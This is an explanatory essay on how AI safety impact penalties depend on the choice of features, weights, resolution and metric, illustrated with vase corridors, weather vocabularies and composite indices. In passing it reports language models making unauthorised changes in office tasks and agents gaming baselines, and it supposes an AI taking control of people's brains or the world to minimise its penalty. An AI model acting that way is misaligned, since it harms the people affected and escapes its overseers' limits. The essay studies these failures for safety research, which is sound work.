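# How the choice of features, weights, resolution and metric decides which changes count as an AI's impact

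## Impact as distance between states, and the four choices it requires

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an AI's action changes the world. AI safety researchers want such a number so that they can penalize an AI for every change beyond its task, which gives it a reason to do the task and leave the rest alone. The usual method is to measure the distance between two descriptions of the world, one in which the AI has acted and one in which it has not. Anyone who does this must choose which properties of the world to describe, how much weight to give each, how finely to measure them, and how to combine the differences into a single number.

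### Why penalise impact

Suppose a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water stands in its path. If only moving the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over, as Amodei, Olah and colleagues point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also damage the sockets, the walls and many other things, and listing them all may not be feasible. A general penalty on change would cover the things the designer forgot. Amodei and colleagues argue that it would also tend to penalize harmful changes, because the room's present state may already reflect what people want, so disturbing it is more likely to do harm than good.

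Lists of forbidden acts work where someone can write them. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model on command-line tasks and penalised it for each destructive command. It committed 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for a model trained on results alone, and both completed only about one in ten tasks. Side effects outside such lists remain common, though. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 language models worked through 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. The figure was still 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal. The benchmark records whether a change was authorised but not how serious it was, which an impact measure would have to supply.

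Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, have a much more powerful AI in mind. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter the spam from an account, and killing a patient is one way to destroy her cancer cells. A designer can keep adding clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the more the AI is able to do, the more clauses the goal needs. They propose to leave the goal crude and to penalise impact instead, by giving the AI the utility function

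U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R is the impact penalty, and μ (the Greek letter mu) is a positive number that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They want u to have an upper bound that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty. If every further paperclip added to u, a large enough pile would pay for any amount of impact; if u stops rising after the first hundred, there is nothing left to buy. The task term has to be there all the same. When Li and Shi trained an agent on penalties with no reward for the task, its task success fell to zero in every training run, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules.

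Later work uses the same formula with different symbols. Amodei and colleagues mention a variant in which the AI has an impact budget and may do whatever serves u best so long as R stays below some threshold. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note that the scale factor can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of impact at which the penalised problem has the same solution as the problem with a fixed limit. In practice, a penalty allows trade-offs that a fixed limit does not. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare an agent that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A flat ban on irreversible change rules out the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty of the right size stops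 the agent from breaking the vase to save a few steps but still lets it make the omelette.

This approach is attractive because "few side effects" may be a simpler idea than "no bad effects". Specifying the latter means spelling out which effects are bad, a question that *low impact*, an encyclopedia-style essay on the proposal, describes as value-laden, complicated and fragile. The idea of having few side effects might have a simple core that designers could write down, or that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training. But this hope depends on R, which is so far undefined.

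### State and baseline

A state is a description of the world, or of a model of the world, at one time. In the small simulated environments where researchers try out impact measures the description is complete: a grid of squares and, for each square, what stands on it. Such an environment is usually a Markov decision process, which means a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. For the real world nobody has a complete description, and one would not help much, since at the level of particles every action changes nearly everything. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore stand in for each possible world with a long list of chosen variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they think that constraining a superintelligent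 AI would take millions if not billions of such entries. (Not every impact measure compares states in this way: Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, work with one that compares how well the agent could still pursue other goals.)

The baseline is the state, or the probability distribution over states, with which the measure compares the result of an action. Using the AI's starting state as the baseline gives it a reason to prevent all change, including changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer; an agent penalised for departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before anyone can eat it. Most proposals instead use inaction, meaning what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein compare with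 the world in which the AI never came on, and propose running the start signal through an unstable gas so that failure has a real, if tiny, probability. But with an inaction baseline, an agent that earns its reward by rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt may afterwards put the vase back, because it breaks in the baseline. Comparing with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action removes that incentive, but Lindner and colleagues observe that for a car at speed on a motorway, skipping an action probably means a crash. A baseline therefore need not be a good state of affairs; *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard of performance.

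### The distance

Once the baseline is fixed, the measure still needs a distance between states. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives a notation for part of it. A *feature* is a property of the state that the measure records. Formally, it is a function φᵢ that takes a state and returns a number, so n features turn a state into a list of n numbers. If a feature is a label, such as the name of the object on a shelf, the difference between two values is 0 if the labels match and 1 otherwise.

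The *resolution* of a feature is how small a difference must be before the measure ignores it. One can build it in as a rounding rule qᵢ, which divides the possible values into steps and treats all values within a step as equal. The *weight* wᵢ is a number, zero or greater, that fixes how much a change in feature i adds to the total. And the *metric* M is the rule that takes all the weights and all the differences and returns one number. For a state s and a baseline state b the distance is then

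d(s, b) = M(w₁, …, wₙ ; δ₁, …, δₙ), where δᵢ = qᵢ(φᵢ(s)) − qᵢ(φᵢ(b))

and the penalty R for an action is the distance d between the state it leads to and the baseline.

In an invented example, Dhaka's air pressure would have been 1,002.3 hectopascals without the AI and is 1,005.6 with it. Rounded down to whole hectopascals, these become 1,002 and 1,005, a difference of 3. If the weight is 2 and the metric is a weighted sum, the change adds 6 to the impact. Rounding down to multiples of ten instead makes both readings 1,000, so the change adds nothing. If a second feature has also changed by 4 after weighting, then with whole-hectopascal rounding a metric that sums the changes gives 10, and a metric that keeps only the largest gives 6.

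The word "metric" is loose here. In mathematics, the distance under a metric must be zero only between identical points, must be the same in both directions, and must never be shorter by a detour than by the direct route. Rounding breaks the first condition, because two different states can then be at distance zero. Some measures in the literature are designed to break the second by counting losses but not gains.

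When the outcome is uncertain, the same four choices apply to probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein sort possible worlds into cells, with two worlds sharing a cell if all their recorded variables agree. For each cell, they compare the probability that the world ends up in it if the AI is switched on with the probability if it is not, and R is the largest gap between the two across all cells. Their features are the variables, their resolution is what they call a "sensible binning" of the continuous ones, and their metric is the maximum. The formula contains no weights, which is also a choice of weights, because every cell then counts the same whichever variables set it apart from its neighbours. R is a gap between two probabilities, so it can never exceed 1, although they introduce the penalty as having no upper bound. Once R reaches 1, further damage does not increase the penalty.

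### Reversals

Researchers knew from the start that such choices matter. Amodei and colleagues warn that the representation of the state and the metric could decide whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, expect both that proposal and Armstrong and Levinstein's to be sensitive to the choice of variables and metric. Much of this sensitivity is harmless, though. If two actions have impacts of 3 and 5 under one measure and 30 and 50 under another, dividing μ by ten cancels the difference.

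A *reversal* is worse. It is a case in which one measure ranks action A above action B and another ranks B above A. If there is any fact about which of the two actions has the greater impact, at least one of the measures has it wrong, and no adjustment of scale will put that measure right. To see why, let B be the action that really does less to the world, and let R say the opposite, so that R(A) is smaller than R(B). An AI that maximises U prefers B only if

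u(B) − u(A) > μ(R(B) − R(A))

The right-hand side is positive for every positive μ. If the two actions serve the task equally well, the left-hand side is zero, so the AI picks A for any positive μ. If B serves the task better, the AI can still choose B when μ is small enough, but it would have chosen B without the penalty. The penalty only increases the task advantage B needs to be chosen, and a larger μ increases it further.

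A threshold on R does no better. A threshold below R(A) forbids both actions, one at R(B) or higher permits both, and one in between permits A and forbids B, which is the wrong way round. Squaring R or taking its logarithm first doesn't help, because any strictly increasing function of R leaves the actions in the same order.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where the impact penalty has this fault. An AI runs the plant, earns reward for output, and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions release harmless waste such as oxygen, and others release poison. In an example with invented numbers, either kind of reaction earns 10 points, the poisonous one releases 2 tonnes of waste, the harmless one releases 8, and idling earns and releases nothing. With a penalty of μ per tonne, the utilities are 10 − 2μ for the poisonous reaction, 10 − 8μ for the harmless one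 and 0 for idling. The AI runs the poisonous reaction below μ = 5 and shuts the plant above it, so no value of μ makes it prefer the harmless reaction. A measure that gave poison a large enough weight per tonne would reverse the order of the two reactions, and tuning μ could then make the AI choose the harmless one.

Tuning μ can fail even when the order is right. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting with a μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowering it gradually. A million steps might have no effect, and the next might skip the safe range entirely, if one exists. In a case like the chemical plant, a better search would not help, because no suitable value of μ exists.

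### A corridor with four vases

Each of the four choices can produce reversals even in a small example. A corridor has 20 squares in a row, numbered from left to right. Four vases that look identical stand on squares 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the one on square 1 is a family urn. Nothing moves unless the AI moves it, so inaction would leave the starting arrangement unchanged, and the choice of baseline makes no difference. The AI has a task that any of five actions would serve equally well, so only R distinguishes between them.

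| Action | What the AI does | The urn ends on | The other vases end on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (baseline) | nothing | 1 | 3, 5, 7 |
| NUDGE | moves every vase one square to the right | 2 | 4, 6, 8 |
| CARRY | takes the vase on square 7 to square 20 | 1 | 3, 5, 20 |
| SHIFT | moves every vase four squares to the right | 5 | 7, 9, 11 |
| SWAP | exchanges the urn and the vase on square 7 | 7 | 1, 3, 5 |
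| BREAK | destroys the vase on square 7 | 1 | 3, 5 |

SWAP is perhaps the awkward one, because a visitor who walked through before and after would notice nothing, yet the family might go to the wrong vase for years. Before reading on, readers may want to rank the five actions from least impact to most by intuition, with ties allowed.

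## Features: which properties of the world are recorded

Suppose that impact in the corridor is the total number of squares the vases travel. NUDGE moves four vases by one square each, so it scores 4. If the measure records only which squares have a vase on them, SWAP scores 0, because squares 1, 3, 5 and 7 have one before and after. If the measure records which vase stands where, SWAP scores 12, because the urn has moved six squares to the right and another vase six squares to the left. NUDGE therefore has the greater impact on the first list of features and SWAP on the second. Omitting which vase is the urn is enough to cause this reversal. The second list doesn't have to tell the three ordinary vases apart. If it marks only the urn, the urn still travels six squares, and the others need at least six more between them to get from squares 3, 5 and 7 to squares 1, 3 and 5, so the total is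 still 12. An engineer working from camera images would probably not record which vase is the urn, although the family would probably list that first.

Proposals for the real world differ in the same way. *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), a post by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), mentions a measure that adds up how far every particle has moved, and proposes another based on what kind of thing each object is. In the proposed measure, the AI estimates the probability that an object is each kind of thing (probably a vase, possibly a jug). It is penalised in proportion to how far its action shifts these probabilities, unless the change is on a list of permitted ones. In the corridor, this measure would ignore NUDGE, CARRY and SHIFT, because a vase that has moved is still a vase. If the AI keeps track of each object as it moves, the measure would also ignore SWAP and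 would penalise only BREAK.

Turner tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with the penalty completed every one without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases. But the side effect tested was breakage, which a record of object identities is good at detecting. TurnTrout admits that the same measure would not penalize passing a powerful magnet over someone's hard drive, because the drive would still be a hard drive. Adding up the movements of particles has a different fault. The total isn't limited to the Earth, so random events elsewhere in the universe could swamp anything the AI does.

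The obvious remedy is to record more. Armstrong and Levinstein want their list of variables to be as broad and diverse as possible, so that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of them. Designers still have to leave out some variables, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which differs between the world with the AI and the world without it whatever the AI does. They can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from random variation. A long list seems a reasonable way to catch an AI that is taking over the world, because the takeover would change variables on almost any such list. Ranking smaller changes is harder, and more information does not necessarily help, because two lists can contain the same information and still rank two changes in opposite orders.

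### The same information in two vocabularies

Philosophers came across this problem while trying to say what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) traces the debate back to Karl Popper, whose own definition turned out to imply that no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. In 1974 Pavel Tichý suggested counting the basic facts that a theory gets right. Suppose the weather can be hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still, and it is actually hot, rainy and windy. Someone who believes it is cold, rainy and windy has made one error, and someone who believes it is cold, dry and still has made three. An impact measure that counts changed features has the same form, with the baseline in place of the truth. The number of features that differ from the baseline is called the Hamming distance.

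David Miller objected by introducing two new words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone who knows which of the words "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" apply can work out whether it is rainy and whether it is windy, so the new vocabulary loses no information. In the table, 1 stands for yes and 0 for no.

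| The weather | Hot, rainy, windy | Features changed | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot, rainy, windy (baseline) | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| cold, rainy, windy | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| cold, dry, windy | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| cold, dry, still | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

The state with one change now has three, and the state with three now has one, because temperature enters into all three new features. Cooling the air while leaving the rain and wind alone breaks both of the agreements that the new words describe. Changing all three conditions preserves both agreements, so only "hot" is different. Now compare an AI action that would only cool the air with one that would also stop the rain and the wind. A measure that counts changed features gives the first action the smaller impact in the original vocabulary and the larger impact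 in the new one, although both vocabularies describe the same weather completely.

Any grounds for calling "rainy" a better feature than "minnesotan" have to come from outside logic. "Minnesotan" is a compound of two simpler ideas only if one starts from "hot" and "rainy". Starting from the new words, one can define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and "windy" as "hot if and only if arizonan", so each vocabulary is a compound of the other in the same way.

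Miller's words are odd, and a practical person may suspect that the trouble is confined to odd words. But the corridor has two perfectly ordinary descriptions that disagree at least as badly. One gives the square on which each vase stands. The other gives the urn's square and then the three gaps, each being the number of squares from one vase to the next in their original order, with a minus sign if the next vase is now to the left. Either description can be worked out from the other. In both cases the measure is the sum of the changes in the four numbers. (BREAK is missing from the table, since a destroyed vase has no final square.)

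| Action | Which squares have a vase | The square of each vase | The urn's square and the three gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| SWAP | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| CARRY | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| SHIFT | 16 | 16 | 4 |

SHIFT moves the urn four squares and leaves every gap at two, so it scores 4 in the last column. SWAP changes the urn's square by 6 and the first and third gaps from 2 to −4, a change of 6 each, so it scores 18. The order of SWAP, CARRY and SHIFT changes completely between the last two columns. Someone who thinks of the vases as an evenly spaced display would describe them by their gaps, and would say that counting each vase separately counts SHIFT's one movement four times. Someone who needs to find a vase in the dark would want the squares. Similar choices arise in physics, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can formulate classical mechanics with either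 mass and position or mass and momentum as the basic quantities.

### Recording every property

A measure that counted every property would avoid favouring one list over another, but the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that it would give every change the same size. The properties would include rain, minnesotan weather and everything else that anyone could define.

The proof is a matter of counting. Suppose the world can be in n different states. A yes-or-no property sorts the states into those that have it and those that lack it, so one can treat the property as the set of states that have it. To build such a set one makes a separate decision, in or out, for each of the n states, which can be done in 2ⁿ ways. There are therefore 2ⁿ properties. Now take any two distinct states, s and t. They differ on a property if the set contains one of them and not the other. Either s is in and t is out,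 or t is in and s is out, which gives two possibilities, and under each of them the other n − 2 states can be in or out in 2ⁿ⁻² ways. The number of properties on which s and t differ is therefore

2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly half of all the properties, whichever two states one started with.

The weather example has eight states and so 256 properties. Cold, rainy and windy weather differs from the baseline on 128 of them, and so does cold, dry and still weather. Watanabe called this result the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it appears to imply that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calculates that any two different things resemble each other to degree one third, if resemblance is the number of properties they share divided by the number that at least one of them has.

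In the formula U = u − μR, the penalty R then becomes the same for any change at all. An AI in the corridor would receive the same penalty for NUDGE, for BREAK and for burning down the building. If μ is large, the AI does nothing. If μ is small enough for it to act, it does whatever serves the task best, regardless of how large the side effects are.

If the world has infinitely many possible states, any two of them share infinitely many properties and differ on infinitely many others, so counting properties still doesn't help distinguish a large change from a small one. Blumson argues that infinity cannot be the source of the problem, because the finite proof doesn't use it. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later treated the ugly duckling theorem and "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour word, as two examples of one kind of relativity, which comes from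 logic and language.

### Natural properties

So a useful measure has to count some properties more than others. The best-known defence of doing this on objective grounds is in the philosopher David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). On Lewis's account, there is a property for every class of things, however miscellaneous, so sharing a property doesn't in itself make things similar. He writes that "if it's distinctions we want, too much structure is no better than none." But a small minority of properties are *natural*. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness also comes in degrees. Being metallic may not be a single basic property, but it can be fairly natural because it depends on a close-knit family of more basic properties.

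If Lewis is right, Miller's example is no longer convincing. Being rainy is presumably more natural than being minnesotan, so the first vocabulary would be the correct one for counting, and the second would give wrong answers because its features are gerrymandered. The designer of an impact measure would then have the definite but difficult job of finding and recording the natural features.

Lewis's examples of the most natural properties come from fundamental physics, such as the charge and mass of particles. Blumson objects that everyday objects do not resemble each other in these respects. An impact measure built on these properties would resemble the sum of particle movements that Turner rejected, and it would not distinguish breaking a vase from the ordinary movement of air in the room. The measure would need to include the more complex properties that depend on the physical ones, but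 philosophers disagree about which of these complex properties exist and what they are like.

Shortening the list does not by itself undo Watanabe's result, because a rule stated purely in terms of logic seems to let in too many properties or too few. Blumson works through several rules for deciding which properties are real. One keeps only the properties that something actually has. It removes many properties, but none that an existing thing has, so the resemblance between any two existing things stays at one third. Another keeps only the most specific properties, those that describe a thing completely. Each thing then has exactly one property, and no two different things share one, so every resemblance is zero. David Armstrong, on whose theory Lewis was building, accepted properties joined by "and" but rejected those formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that this too leaves each thing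 with at most one property.

It is also unclear how anyone would know which features count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who learns only that it is raining. If the features that count are hot, rainy and windy, this person knows that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy", because the two differ only over the rain. If Miller's features are the ones that count, the person can't tell which is closer. Evidence might help show which features are natural, for instance by showing which of them enter into causal relations. One could then assign a probability to each candidate list of features and average the distances. This is perhaps the most useful suggestion in the debate for an AI designer. It works well for the weather, since rain wets the streets at any temperature, while it is hard to think of anything that minnesotan weather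 causes as such. The corridor is harder, because a vase's square determines whether it blocks a door, and the gap between two vases determines whether a trolley can pass between them. Both descriptions could therefore count as causal, but they rank SWAP and SHIFT in opposite orders.

Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In his view, a possible state is partly defined by which other states are next to it. "Cold, rainy, windy" is one step from the truth in the first vocabulary, but its supposed translation is three steps from the truth in the second, so the translation must be wrong somewhere. There are then two sets of possibilities, each with its own distances, and no contradiction between them. But people who describe the same weather in different vocabularies can then no longer compare results, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards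 as worrying for anyone who believes that science makes progress. The problem is worse for an AI, which has to choose between two actions and can't do so just by knowing that each vocabulary is right in its own terms.

Some philosophers doubt that the distinction is needed at all. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to rework Lewis's other theories so that they do without perfectly natural properties. This may well succeed as philosophy, but it removes a possible answer to the designer's question without replacing it. Blumson concludes that resemblance does depend on shared properties, with each property weighted by "naturalness or importance". The difference between the two matters to a designer, because naturalness, if it exists, doesn't depend on anyone caring about it, while a property can be important to one person and not to another, as with the family urn.

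### Independence of the representation

In September 2018 Turner listed requirements for impact measures, including that a measure should not depend on how the AI represents the world. If an AI described the world differently but took the same actions, with the same effects, it should calculate roughly the same impact. (Turner no longer endorses using the list to grade measures.) The requirement is attractive because an AI's representation can change. Turner gives the example of an AI that is penalized for breaking up a tiled floor. If the AI comes to represent the floor as many separate tiles, removing some of them no longer counts as breaking up an object, so the penalty disappears even though the damage is the same. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced AI may predict the consequences of its actions better if it revises its own features, but the designers would then have no control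 over how fine-grained those features are.

No useful distance between states can be strictly independent of how the states are described. Suppose a distance d stays the same under any recoding that gives different states different descriptions. Take any two pairs of distinct states, (s, t) and (s′, t′). Some recoding gives s the description that s′ had and t the description that t′ had. Since recoding makes no difference, d(s, t) must equal d(s′, t′). Every pair of distinct states is therefore the same distance apart, so every change counts as the same size. Counting all properties equally has the same result, as the ugly duckling theorem shows.

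The penalty that Armstrong and Levinstein propose, the largest gap in any cell's probability, passes Miller's test. Both weather vocabularies divide the possibilities into the same eight cells, so switching between them does not change the penalty. But the penalty depends on how likely a change is and not on how big it is. Suppose that the weather would certainly have been hot, rainy and windy without the AI. An action that is certain to cool the air lowers the probability of that cell from 1 to 0 and scores 1, and so does an action that is certain to change all three conditions. The penalty also still depends on which variables the designers chose, since dropping the wind would merge the eight cells into four.

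A weaker requirement would be that the measure stay the same under reasonable recodings. Armstrong and Levinstein hope for something similar in an alternative that compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions. The descriptors they use, such as means and variances, depend on the underlying metric, but ideally would be very similar for a wide variety of "natural metrics". Such agreement would be good evidence, but someone has to say which metrics are natural.

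For numerical features there is a more precise version. Miller published a numerical form of the paradox in 1975, in which a change of variables reverses the order of two theories' predictions by their closeness to observation. Eyre (2023), in *Resolution of the Miller-Popper paradox*, proposes to resolve it by taking account of the errors and uncertainties in both observations and predictions. A standard tool in statistics, the Mahalanobis distance, shows how uncertainty can help. Write δ for the list of differences and Σ for the table of how much each feature varies and how the variations go together (the covariance matrix). The squared distance is

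d² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ

If the features are recoded by a linear rule A, such as the rule that turns squares into gaps, δ becomes Aδ and Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, the A's cancel, and d is unchanged. SHIFT and CARRY would then keep their order in both descriptions of the corridor. But the corridor's vases move only when the AI moves them, so their natural variation is zero and d is undefined. Someone would have to choose a variation to use, and different choices can reverse the order again. The cancellation also fails for nonlinear recodings.

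A measure can do better if it uses facts about the world beyond descriptions of single states. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability, for example, penalises an agent for making states unreachable that it could have reached from the baseline. Renaming the states does not affect which of them lead to which. In the corridor, an agent that can carry vases can undo NUDGE, CARRY, SHIFT and SWAP but not BREAK, whether the states are described in terms of squares or gaps. Such a measure therefore does not depend on the names of the features, though it still depends on how finely they divide the world. TurnTrout points out that entropy may prevent an agent from ever returning the universe to exactly the same configuration, so applying the measure literally to the real world would fail even with a perfect simulator. Someone still has to choose features by deciding which differences between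 configurations matter.

Designers who have a neural network learn the features still choose them indirectly, through how they train it. TurnTrout considers measuring distances in a learned space, where similar objects should lie close together, but says that this needs further investigation. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the distance that researchers use in training often influences what the network learns. The L1 distance, which adds up absolute differences, pushes small values towards zero, so the network tends to tell states apart by a few distinctive features.

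By 2019 Turner had concluded that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. A person who receives a $20,000 bonus is equally pleased whether or not they know what matter is made of, which suggests that the sense of a big change doesn't depend on any particular description of the world. Turner instead proposes measuring how much an action changes agents' ability to get what they want. Lindner and colleagues observe that the measure that came out of this work requires designers to specify which tasks the AI might want to carry out in future, so they need a list of goals instead of a list of features.

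## Weights: how much each recorded change counts

Two designers who agree on every feature can still disagree about which action has the greater impact, because a list of features doesn't specify how much each one counts. In an example from Armstrong, an AI is looking for a cure for cancer, and its penalty is a weighted sum of changes in a huge number of variables, including the average surface temperature of Venus. While the AI works, Venus warms by one degree.

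A designer who wants few side effects should give the temperature of Venus a tiny weight. The measure is meant to protect things like human survival and happiness, and most people would gladly accept Venus being a degree warmer in exchange for a cure for cancer. A designer who wants low impact, meaning an AI with no general effect on the world, should give Venus a larger weight than almost anything on Earth. Only an immensely powerful AI could change something so massive and so far away, so even one degree of warming would mean that the attempt to contain the AI had failed.

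Neither designer is wrong about Venus, because one uses the weight to represent how bad a change is and the other uses it to represent how strongly the change suggests that the AI has become too powerful. Armstrong and Levinstein include the rotational speed of Io, a moon of Jupiter, in their list of variables, which makes sense only for the second purpose.

The purposes also tend to go with different baselines. An AI can always match a do-nothing baseline by doing nothing. A designer worried about side effects might compare the result with a world in which cancer is gone and nothing terrible has happened, and the AI may be unable to reach such a world. It then has to accept larger departures from the baseline in some variables to get smaller ones in others, at rates that depend on the weights. Armstrong worries that the AI might get the lowest total penalty by taking control of everyone's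 brain. It would be penalised for the metal in people's heads, but it could then direct human behaviour to bring all the other variables close to the baseline.

### A reversal between Venus and ten deaths

Let action A warm Venus by one degree and kill nobody, and let action B kill ten people and leave Venus alone. Write v for the weight on a degree and h for the weight on a death. The weighted sums are

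d(A) = v × 1 + h × 0 = v

d(B) = v × 0 + h × 10 = 10h

so the order flips where v = 10h. With h = 1 and v = 0.001, A scores 0.001 and B scores 10. With h = 1 and v = 1,000, A scores 1,000 and B still scores 10. If the two actions serve the task equally well, an AI with the second set of weights will kill the ten people. Someone who wants both kinds of protection can raise both weights, but the ratio v/h still decides which action the AI prefers.

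Weights in a sum are therefore exchange rates, which fix how much of one thing makes up for a loss of another. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, makes the same point and notes that people think of a weight as the importance of a variable instead.

### Verdicts that no weights can reverse

Some comparisons do not depend on the exchange rates. Write aᵢ for the size of the change that A makes in feature i, and bᵢ for the size of the change that B makes. All weights are positive, since a weight of zero amounts to leaving the feature out. The difference between the two impacts is

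d(A) − d(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

A *dominates* B if it changes every feature at least as much as B does, and at least one feature more. Then no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A has the greater impact whatever the weights.

Suppose instead that A changes feature j more than B does, while B changes feature k more than A does. If every weight except wⱼ is 1, the term wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) grows without limit as wⱼ grows, and the rest of the sum stays the same, so a large enough wⱼ puts A first. Likewise, a large enough wₖ puts B first when the other weights are 1. Therefore, when neither A nor B dominates, the choice of positive weights can put either one first.

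Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved essentially this rule for indices that rank countries, in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*. They also point out that transforming a feature's scale, for instance by taking the square or the logarithm of each change, doesn't affect dominance as long as larger values stay larger. This is because actions are compared one feature at a time.

The corridor has few such comparisons. The table shows how many squares each vase moves and the weighted sum for two sets of weights.

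| Action | Urn | Vase from 3 | Vase from 5 | Vase from 7 | All weights 1 | Urn 4, others 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| SWAP | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| CARRY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| SHIFT | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 28 |

Only one of the six possible pairs keeps the same order whatever the weights, because SHIFT dominates NUDGE. SWAP has less impact than SHIFT when all the vases count equally, but more when the urn counts over three times as much as an ordinary vase.

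A comparison that holds for all weights on one list of features may not hold on another list. If the list is the urn's square and the three gaps, SWAP changes every number at least as much as SHIFT does, and some of them more. SWAP therefore dominates SHIFT, and no weights on that list can rank SHIFT higher, although equal weights on the other list do.

Longer lists usually make dominance rarer. If the sizes of the changes are unrelated across features, A has the larger change in any given feature with probability 1/2, and in all m features with probability 1/2ᵐ. The same is true of B, so one dominates the other with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, a formula that *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) gives for optimisation problems with many goals. The probability is one in four with three features and one in 512 with ten. Armstrong and Levinstein think a superintelligent AI would require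 more than a million features, and with a million the probability is a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point.

Real features tend to move together, though, so more comparisons hold whatever the weights. Foster and colleagues compared 177 countries on the three features of the Human Development Index (health, education and income) and found that in 69.8% of the comparisons, no choice of weights could reverse the result. For two indices with ten features each, the figures were 6.5% and 1.5%, which are well above one in 512 but still too low to be much use to a designer.

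One AI's impact dominates another's only if the first AI changes every feature more. An AI that takes over the world would presumably change most features more than one that makes a cup of tea. But if the takeover doesn't heat the kettle, making tea changes the kettle's temperature more, and weights that count this feature heavily enough rank the tea above the takeover.

Nobody would choose those weights, so it is reasonable to ask only that a verdict hold for every set of weights within some sensible range. When Foster and colleagues let the weights move a quarter of the way from equal weights towards putting all the weight on one feature, 91.8% of the Human Development Index comparisons held. This is probably the best that a designer can do without settling the weights exactly. It works less well for Venus. The two purposes call for ratios v/h that differ by a factor of a million in the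 example above, and a range that included both would leave the order of A and B undecided. The designer therefore has to settle the purpose before choosing a sensible range.

### Units, duplicates and equal weights

If a designer doesn't choose weights, the units of measurement determine them. Suppose one action moves a crate 400 metres, another warms a water tank by 3 degrees, and the measure adds up the numbers. The crate scores 400 and the tank 3 when distance is in metres, but the crate's score falls to 0.4 when distance is in kilometres, so the order reverses. Switching from metres to kilometres has the same effect as dividing the weight on distance by 1,000. *Minkowski distances and standardisation for clustering and classification of high dimensional data* (2019) notes that a change of units can affect the result of every method it considers for combining variables.

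Duplicate measurements have a similar effect. If a city is recorded by 1,000 thermometers and one census, and every entry has a weight of 1, warming the city by a tenth of a degree changes each reading by 0.1 and scores 100 in total, while driving out 50 people scores 50. With a single thermometer, the warming would score 0.1. In the OECD's terms, two indicators that measure the same thing, with weights w₁ and w₂, give that thing a weight of w₁ + w₂.

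Foster and colleagues prove that copies do no harm if they share the original's weight, so each thermometer should have a weight of 1/1,000. But it can be hard to decide what counts as a copy. The OECD gives the example of the percentage of a country's businesses that use the internet and the percentage that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003. These might measure the same thing or two different aspects of how firms adopt technology, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

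This matters for any measure that adds up millions of variables. If designers collect them from whatever sensors already exist, the heaviest weights will go to whatever people find cheap to record. (Armstrong and Levinstein's own penalty avoids the problem of exact copies, because a second identical thermometer doesn't divide the possible worlds into any more cells.)

The effect of equal weights depends on the units and on which features are listed, so choosing them isn't neutral. If nine features describe the economy and one describes wildlife, weighting the features equally gives the economy 90% of the total weight, while weighting the two groups equally gives it half.

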